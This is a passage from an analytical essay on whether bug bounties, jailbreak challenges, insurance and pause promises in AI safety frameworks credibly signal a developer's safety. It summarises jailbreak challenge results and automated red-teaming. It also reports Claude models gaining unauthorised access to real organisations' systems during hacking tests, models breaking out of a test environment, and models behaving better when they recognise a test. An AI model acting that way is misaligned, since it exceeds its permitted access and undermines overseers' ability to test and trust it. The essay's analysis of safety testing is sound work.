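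The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. The price and exclusions of the insurance are not public, so it is weak evidence of safety. Its limit is also below the $500 million needed to deter the unsafe developer in our example.

Insurers have much better evidence about driverless cars. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. The study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo helped to write the study, but claims are harder for a company to manipulate than its own count of crashes, because they are filed by people seeking compensation.

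In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla owners roughly half the usual rate for miles driven with Full Self-Driving on. Lemonade will lose money if those miles are as dangerous as ordinary ones, although a young insurer might accept some losses to attract customers. The discount applies to cars with a driver watching the road, so it doesn't show how safely the same cars would drive alone.

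In the Swiss Re study, Waymo had 11 claims over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have about 104, which is enough data for a fairly confident comparison. But an AI developer with a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure would take 10,000 years, on average, to have 100 of them. An insurer can't wait for claims to distinguish this developer from one with a 10% chance, so it will have to look at how the two companies build and test their systems.

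## Bug bounties and public challenges

A developer can pay people to find failures before they hurt anyone. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who find and report a flaw, and a public challenge is a similar offer for a limited time. The developer pays only when somebody succeeds, so the offer costs more, on average, if the system has more flaws. It therefore passes the first of the five tests, as a warranty does, but it fails the second at the usual payouts.

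### What an unclaimed reward can prove

Suppose skilled testers find a serious flaw once per 10,000 hours of searching in a safe system and once per 1,000 hours in an unsafe one. If a bounty attracts 3,000 hours of work a year, the safe developer will pay 0.3 rewards a year on average and the unsafe developer will pay three. At $25,000 per reward, the bounty will cost the safe developer $7,500 a year and the unsafe one $75,000. Since being believed safe is worth $50 million a year in the running example, both developers will offer the bounty. The reward would have to be about $17 million to deter the unsafe one.

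Outsiders can learn much more from the search itself. The table shows how likely each result would be for the two systems.

| Hours of skilled search | Serious flaws found | Chance of this if safe | Chance of this if unsafe | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 99% | 90% | Safe, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 37% | Safe, by 2.5 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 74% | 5% | Safe, by 15 to 1 |
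| 3,000 | 1 | 22% | 15% | Safe, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 3% | 22% | Unsafe, by 6.7 to 1 |

An outsider who starts out thinking the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe should put the chance that it is safe at 94% after 3,000 hours of searching that finds nothing, but at only 52% after 100 hours. A developer's announcement that nobody has claimed its reward therefore gives outsiders almost no evidence of safety unless it also says how long people tried.

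The strength of this evidence also depends on how skilled the testers are and whether they report the flaws they find. If they are beginners who find flaws a tenth as fast as skilled testers, 3,000 hours without a reported flaw favour "safe" by only 1.3 to 1. If they are skilled but half of those who find a flaw don't report it, the ratio is about 4 to 1.

### Cracking contests

Companies that sell encryption have long offered prizes to anyone who can break it. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) argued that surviving such a contest does not obviously make a product more trustworthy. Sponsors often hide how the product works and accept only one kind of break. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher offered a prize for decrypting some text they had published. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly.

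Schneier also pointed out that nobody knows how much competent work a contest attracts, since ten people who spend 100 hours each may all try the same thing. And the prizes are usually too small. He put a competent analyst's time at $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work. At that rate, the 3,000 hours in the table would cost $375,000. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply to his essay, added that someone who breaks a product may say nothing until it goes on sale and the flaw is worth more.

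He allowed some exceptions. He thought the security company RSA ran good contests because it set mathematical problems that researchers already wanted to solve. His own team published the whole design of its cipher Twofish and then offered $10,000 for the best criticism of it, without defining in advance what a winning attack looked like. He trusted a design based on how much analysis it had received, which is also what matters in the calculation above.

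The messaging app Telegram faced the same objections in December 2013, when it offered $200,000 to anyone who could recover an email address from encrypted messages between two accounts. Contestants could only read the traffic, whereas a real attacker might alter messages or take over the server. Moxie Marlinspike, a cryptographer who was developing a competing app, responded by describing a deliberately terrible system that would have survived the same contest.

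Nobody won Telegram's prize. But during the contest, a Russian programmer studied the app's design and found that its server could have been used to spy on supposedly secret chats. Telegram paid him $100,000, even though the rules didn't cover his discovery. The payment is some evidence that Telegram took criticism seriously. His discovery also showed that the app could have a serious weakness even if nobody could win the contest. The following year, Telegram held a second contest that let contestants interfere with the traffic, and nobody won that either.

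### Bernstein's guarantees

In March 1997, Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail, his program for handling email. His rules, in *The qmail security guarantee*, exclude faults in other software and attacks that only overload the server. At Schneier's rate, $500 would buy four hours of an expert's time. Qmail's use on many mail servers was better evidence of its security, because it gave attackers their own reasons to study the program. Bernstein counted fourteen holes in the rival program sendmail in 1996 and 1997.

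In May 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski reported flaws that appeared when qmail had several gigabytes of memory to use. Bernstein denied that they were security holes, arguing that nobody gives that much memory to the part of qmail that receives messages. He didn't pay a reward or change the program.

Fifteen years later, the security company Qualys examined qmail again. It reported in *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) that Bernstein was right about the part he had named, because every version it checked limited that part's memory. But none of them limited the memory of the part that delivers messages to users. Qualys built a working attack on the default configuration of qmail in Debian, a popular operating system. Bernstein answered that he ran every part of qmail under a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. Qualys told Guninski that Bernstein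 regarded the flaw as a fault in the operating system's startup scripts and paid nothing.

Solar Designer (2020), in *Re: Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, searched qmail's files and found no instruction to set a memory limit. The only mention of one seemed to be in Bernstein's denial. So an administrator who followed the instructions was exposed, whoever was to blame. Bernstein had a reputation to protect, though he surely wasn't trying to save $500. His page still states that nobody has found a security hole in qmail.

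Bernstein made a similar offer for djbdns, his software for looking up internet addresses, and eventually raised the reward from $500 to $1,000. His terms, in *The djbdns security guarantee*, make his judgement final. Abbas (2001), in *Re: BIND, djbdns, commercialization*, objected that offering money is easy when hardly anyone uses the software.

In March 2009, however, Bernstein paid Matthew Dempsky for finding a flaw in djbdns, even though it affected only people who used the software in a way its documentation discouraged. Bernstein also apologised and advised those affected to install Dempsky's patch. *D.J. Bernstein, I salute you!* (Ristic, 2009) quotes his ruling that the flaw counted because it broke the security users could expect "in a reasonable situation". By that standard, the owner of a Debian server with ordinary settings seems to have had at least as good a case in 2020. The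 2009 payment is good evidence that Bernstein would sometimes rule against himself, but users couldn't rely on him to do it every time.

### Anthropic's challenges

AI developers use bounties to test whether outsiders can jailbreak a model, that is, get it to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Its challenges tested "classifiers", separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions.

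Anthropic invited 405 people to the first challenge, in 2024, and about 183 took an active part, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Participants tried to obtain answers to ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants worked for 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

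If the search rates in the table applied here, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would favour a safe system by about 70 to 1. But the system also refused about 44% of ordinary customers' requests, so Anthropic could not have sold it. One reported attack had seemed to succeed completely, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had deployed the classifiers and didn't count it against them. That distinction is useful for engineers, but a deployment mistake can be as dangerous for the public as a weak classifier, as it was for qmail's users. The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour, so experts who charge Schneier's rate would have needed some other reason to take part.

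In February 2025 Anthropic opened an eight-level jailbreak challenge to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chats by 339 participants. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several different jailbreaks. The public probably faced a less strict version of the classifiers, because Anthropic had been working to reduce refusals of harmless requests. Even so, the earlier result would have been a poor guide to how the version available to customers would perform.

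Anthropic then ran further bounties, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for four designs. It counts a flaw as serious if it yields detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Classifier design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
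| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A quick check, then a thorough one | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| The final design | 198,000 | 1 | None |

This is much better evidence than an unclaimed prize, because outsiders can see how hard people tried. It also shows how much searching it takes to distinguish good systems from slightly better ones. Testers would still have found at most one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time if the final design had been no better than the first, and nearly half the time if it had been only as good as the second.

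According to a footnote, none of the bounty's participants found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts working outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore made the design look stronger against the most capable attackers than it was.

### When the developer's own search finds more

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing tests that would outperform hundreds of bounty participants, according to *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of its safety framework. That October it compared an automated system for attacking its own safeguards with the bounties it had run from April to September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the automated system took at most 48 hours, and that Anthropic brought forward a goal it had scheduled for January 2027.

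*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report by 智东西, compares human testers with Anvil, a system built on Anthropic's own model Claude. In one bounty on biological safeguards, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than people had in 23 of 24 biological tests and tied in the other. In a test for leaks of confidential information, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

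Anthropic had an interest in praising its new tool, but it was also publicizing holes in its own safeguards, which makes the comparison easier to believe. A bounty is therefore weak evidence of safety if only people working by hand have tried and failed to claim it. An attacker with a capable model might find in an afternoon what those people missed in seven weeks. Even if the 430 hours had turned up nothing, that result would have favoured "safe" by only 1.5 to 1 at the rates in the first table.

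An outside bounty still adds something the developer's own search can't, because the developer decides what to publish about its search. A careless developer could run a weak version of Anvil, or run a strong one and not publish the results. Outside testers can contradict the developer's account. They may also think of attacks that a system built on the developer's own model would overlook.

A bounty can also measure how thorough the developer's search was. Suppose a developer finds 40 flaws and gives the list to an independent body before the bounty opens. Outsiders then find 10 flaws, 8 of which are on the list. This suggests that the developer found about 80% of the flaws, and so that there are about 50 in total, including 8 that neither group has found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the easy ones. If only 2 of the outsiders' 10 flaws had been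 on the list, the estimate would be 200. The developer would have to leave the listed flaws unrepaired during the bounty, so this method would work best on an unreleased system.

Outsiders are using automation too. By August 2025, an AI system from the startup Xbow had reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). A developer that wanted its bounty to be a hard test could pay for participants' computing and let them use the best automated tools.

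### The terms of the offer

The major AI companies' bounties cover different things. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes one programme for its classifiers and another for ordinary security flaws. The classifier programme began testing unreleased safeguards in 2025 and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The security programme, to which Anthropic had moved all its vulnerability reports by May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), does not pay for jailbreaks.

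OpenAI raised the top reward in its security programme from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Later that year it separately offered $25,000 to the first invited tester to find a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers. In 2026 it added a safety bounty for problems such as agents that leak a user's data when they follow hidden instructions. Google opened a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000, including bonuses. It covers attacks that steal data or take unauthorised actions in a user's account, but not jailbreaks or problems with a model's alignment.

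All three companies have a bug bounty, but they don't all pay for the same things, and a customer could easily assume that they do. Outsiders can draw conclusions only about what a bounty covers. Even a classifier that withstands every attack gives no protection while it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to models without the filters. Anthropic itself thought that a malicious person could probably have got such a job before April 2026. A bounty on the filters would not have revealed this access.

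The reward should also be reasonable compared with what the flaw would sell for elsewhere. Brokers have offered more than $2 million for methods of secretly taking over a mobile phone. If a criminal group would pay $200,000 for a dependable jailbreak, a developer offering $25,000 will hear mainly from people who wouldn't have sold it to criminals anyway. Those people may be most of the testers, but the developer can't tell how many others there are.

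Bernstein's refusal in 2020 is a good reason to have someone other than the developer settle disputes. A panel could rule on whether a flaw counts, with the reward held in an account that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic graded the reports in its challenges against a published standard, which helps, but outsiders can't check how it applied the standard to answers it has to keep secret.

Testers' right to publish matters for the same reason. OpenAI required participants in its 2025 biological bounties to sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders depend on the company to tell them what was found. A developer has good reasons not to publish a working method for getting weapons advice, but it can release the number of testers, their hours, the number and severity of the flaws and the total it paid without helping an attacker. It could also let testers publish the details of a flaw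 once it has been fixed, or after a set period if it hasn't.

People also need to know that they won't be punished for looking for flaws. A tester who attacks a model's safeguards usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company could close their account or, in some cases, sue under laws against computer misuse. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to take either step against people testing in good faith. The terms of Anthropic's security programme give the company "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith. This might deter cautious researchers, especially those whose findings would embarrass the company. If fewer people search, the absence of reported flaws is weaker evidence that a system is safe.

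A safe harbour has little downside for a careful developer, which wants to hear about its flaws, but it could seriously hurt a developer with a lot to hide, which can no longer threaten the people who find them. So safe-harbour terms may distinguish careful developers from careless ones better than the size of the prize does.

### Failures that nobody provokes

A misuse bounty tests what a hostile person can get out of a system. A model can also be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and may then do harm even when nobody is attacking it.

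In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company found this by reviewing records of past tests. It had begun the review after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking for these tests, so a perfect result in a jailbreak challenge would have given no warning of what the models did.

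Developers can offer rewards for finding misaligned behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI ran a contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, and it invited reports of deception and sabotage. But such reports are hard to judge. A tester can ask a model to play a villain, and the judges then have to decide whether its lies are evidence of how it would behave otherwise. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The most serious failures might happen only in long tasks with access to valuable systems, and outsiders rarely have permission to run such tasks. An unclaimed reward for misalignment would therefore be weaker evidence than an unclaimed reward for jailbreaks, even after the same number of hours of testing.

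### Floods of reports

Someone has to read every report, and AI has made reports very easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. They had paid out about $100,000 since 2019, but by 2025 fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw, down from more than one in seven in earlier years. If each report takes $400 worth of an engineer's time, the cost of reading reports rose from about $2,700 to $8,000 per real flaw, not counting the bounty.

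Safe and unsafe developers both have to pay to have worthless reports read, so outsiders can't use this expense to tell them apart. The expense also gives careful developers a legitimate reason to close a bounty. Outsiders who see one close should ask whether the developer still accepts reports without paying for them.

AI has also made it much easier to find real flaws. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with the help of an Anthropic model, and Cloudflare found 2,000 in its own systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that teams can no longer check and repair flaws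 as fast as the model finds them.

A developer whose system has more flaws spends more on repairs, though not on handling worthless reports. If each repair costs $5,000 and automated testers find 20 flaws in a safe system and 2,000 in an unsafe one, the repairs cost $100,000 and $10 million. Both amounts are less than the $50 million each developer gains from being believed, so both could run the bounty. But an unsafe developer would soon have trouble keeping up if it promised to fix every serious flaw within 90 days and to publish how many it hadn't fixed in time. That number would be better evidence of how safe its system is than the offer of a reward.

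## Promising in advance to pause

Finding a flaw does little good if the developer releases the model anyway. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and have promised to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards aren't ready in time. A developer gives up little by promising this if it expects to be ready, but a lot if it expects to miss its own conditions.

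### What the promise costs

Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance each year of having to pause because its safeguards are late, and a careless one has a 50% chance. A pause costs either of them $200 million in lost sales, and being believed careful is worth $50 million a year. Promising to pause then costs the careful developer an average of $10 million a year and the careless one $100 million, so only the careful one makes the promise.

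A promise to pause is evidence about how well a developer prepares, which is not quite the same as how safe its system is. A company whose models are years behind its rivals' could also make this promise and give up almost nothing, because its models won't soon be dangerous enough to require a pause.

The calculation assumes that developers keep their word. When the time comes to pause, a developer can compare what it would lose by pausing with what it would lose by not pausing, and choose the smaller loss. The table shows how this affects the signal.

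| Terms of the promise | Average yearly cost to the careful developer | Average yearly cost to the careless developer | Who promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer always pauses | $10 million | $100 million | Only the careful one |
| It can break the promise and lose $60 million in reputation | $3 million | $30 million | Both |
| Breaking the promise costs $300 million, but outsiders notice only one time in five | $3 million | $30 million | Both |
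| The promise lapses if a rival is careless, which is the case four times in five | $2 million | $20 million | Both |
| The developer always pauses, but rivals overtake it and it loses $2 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | Neither |

Outsiders may well not notice a broken promise, because the developer usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The developer can also rewrite its policy before the promise requires a pause, which looks better than breaking it. If developers could do this without penalty, the promise in our example would deter the careless developer only if that developer thought the promise would more likely than not still be in force when it was needed.

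### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", groups of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

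Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start, which the company later widened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, compares the two wordings. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless "bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. In October 2024 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

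The 2023 exception required a bad actor and an imminent disaster. The 2024 exception, which Anthropic put in a footnote, required only a competitor with weaker safeguards, which is close to normal in a crowded industry. As late as May 2025, the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the promise much firmer than it was.

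That May 2025 version also narrowed a requirement shortly before Anthropic had to meet it. Level 3 security would no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards the same month. The company argued that the dangers at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of theft. This may well be right, but a developer would publish much the same explanation whether it was correcting a badly drawn requirement or weakening one it was about to miss.

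Something similar happened with the threshold for AI that can do AI research. Under the 2025 policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include the junior-researcher threshold.

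### The 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some stricter ones planned for future models, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into the recommendations. It also added regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review, and a published list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

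Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its promise was that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A developer in this position is like the one in the table above that would lose $2 billion by pausing. A careful company in that position would be unwise to promise to pause, so withdrawing the promise does not prove that Anthropic has become careless.

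Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected its thresholds to be clear, but found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly persuade governments or competitors to act on evidence that had left it unsure. It also cited the US political climate and a RAND report that found the highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

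The old policy also discouraged candour, because a developer that must pause whenever it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it. Suppose the tests are ambiguous, and reasonable experts would put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold anywhere from 30% to 70%. If declaring it crossed would cost the company $200 million and not declaring it would cost nothing, the company will probably find the arguments for 30% persuasive, even if its staff are honest. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's justifications.

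A November 2026 report is at least consistent with the idea that weaker consequences make a company more forthcoming. Shortly before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story. The announcement could have alarmed investors, but it did not oblige the company to stop, so it is a much weaker signal than the same announcement would have been under the old policy.

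### The competitor clauses

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. After readers objected to version 3.0, Anthropic made it explicit in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two promises to delay, both carried over from version 3.0. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will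 delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In any other situation, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing.

Neither promise covers the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. It will also seldom have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. If it had five competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Anthropic also acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies.

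The company also decides what counts as "highly capable", and it has changed the definition twice in 2026. For AI research, the test in version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under the current definition, if developers normally make models nine times better in a year, counting both computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate would mean making them 81 times better in a year.

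Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research while other things slow it down by the same amount. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue without accelerating. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on estimating how fast progress would have been without the tools, which nobody can observe. Anthropic itself writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

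For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent research group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an outside judge with good access may not be able to tell when a developer has reached the point at which it promised to pause.

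### Was it a broken promise?

PC Gamer presented the revision as Anthropic ditching its defining safety promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected this reaction. In *Responsible scaling policy v3* he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

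Karnofsky is right about the text. Anthropic isn't known to have trained a model in breach of the commitment while it was in force, and it withdrew the commitment before the stricter levels became due. But for someone who relied on the promise, withdrawing it is little different from breaking it. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to reach that point.

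Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic still evaluates itself. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises that would have been little burden, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

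In their view, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, since using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They were also less troubled than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If well-informed observers already doubted that it would pause, the promise had given them very little information about the company for some time.

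After the revision, outsiders should give less weight to any developer's promise to pause. Anthropic had more reputation to lose than most, because it had presented itself as the cautious company, written the first such policy and recruited people who cared about it. Its promise lasted 29 months. If a company like that withdraws a promise because keeping it may become too expensive, it's hard to see why outsiders should give a less cautious company even odds of keeping one. At less than even odds, a careless developer in our example is no longer deterred from making the promise.

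A newer promise is even weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may be sincere, but the promise depends on what the company believes, which outsiders can't observe, so a careless developer could make the same promise without giving anything up.

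A delay of fixed length is easier to check. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company still decides which models qualify, but after that it only has to count the days. But a careful developer and a careless one would lose the same two weeks, so the promise does little to show which kind of developer is making it.

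### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's. The versions they published in 2025 leave both companies room to respond to competitors.

| Developer | When it would stop | What it may do if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | If it is clearly ahead, or every close rival has strong safeguards | It has made no promise to delay |
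| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a model reaches the "critical" level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, on certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It "may" put work on hold until safeguards are adequate | Decline to adopt the measures in its framework |

OpenAI's wording was the most demanding of the three in one respect. The company could lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival had released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It would also have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement matters most for signalling, because outsiders would learn from it that the original promise no longer held, although OpenAI itself would still judge whether each condition was met.

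Google DeepMind's framework was open about how weakly it bound the company. It described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them, and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later. A customer comparing the three companies in 2025 might have ranked Anthropic's promise well above Google's, but would have overestimated how long the difference would last.

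### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen AI companies made a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as testing, security and reporting flaws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned these into a detailed scoring sheet and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

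A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and some of those companies may have had good security that they didn't describe. But outsiders deciding whether to trust the next promise have only the same public evidence. If nobody can tell whether a company has kept a promise, breaking it won't hurt the company's reputation.

A second set of promises is closer to a pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Publishing a document is about the easiest promise to keep and check, but Williams and Freund counted only twelve companies with such a framework in early 2026, a year after the deadline. No comparable count exists for the promise not to develop dangerous models, because each company sets its own thresholds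 and mostly judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

Anthropic has reported some of its own lapses. In October 2024, it reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and not designed one set to provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged the added risk to be minimal. Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering these details, but it also responded to the late tests by extending the testing interval from three months to six, and to the missing margin by relaxing the requirement.

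Anthropic's record on nonbinding goals looks better. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal for automated attacks on its own safeguards nearly three months early. That is some evidence of effort, though meeting the goal didn't require giving up any sales.

### Making the promise harder to undo

A company could give somebody else a say over changes to its promise to pause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model largely by arguing that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for one executive to make a decision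 quietly. However, the trust is only consulted on changes to the policy, and the board approved the removal of the pause commitment. Requiring the trust's agreement and six months' public notice before any weakening of the policy would be a stronger obstacle.

A developer could back its promise with a contract, placing $300 million with an independent body and losing it if a panel found that the developer had continued past a stated threshold without the required safeguards. In our example, this would cost the careful developer at most $15 million a year on average, and the careless one up to $150 million if pausing cost more than the deposit, so only the careful one would sign. But if pausing would cost $2 billion, either developer would rather lose the deposit. The contract could therefore be a good signal of care and still fail to produce a pause. To produce one, the deposit would have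 to exceed what the company expected to lose by stopping.

Some of these documents now have legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In our example, that maximum is half a percent of what a pause would cost. The law doesn't require a promise to pause, and a company that changes its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

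The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it commit to proceeding with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If regulators caught one violation in three and imposed the maximum fine each time, the average penalty per violation would be $200 million, about the cost of the pause in our example. The company still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to defend them to a regulator.

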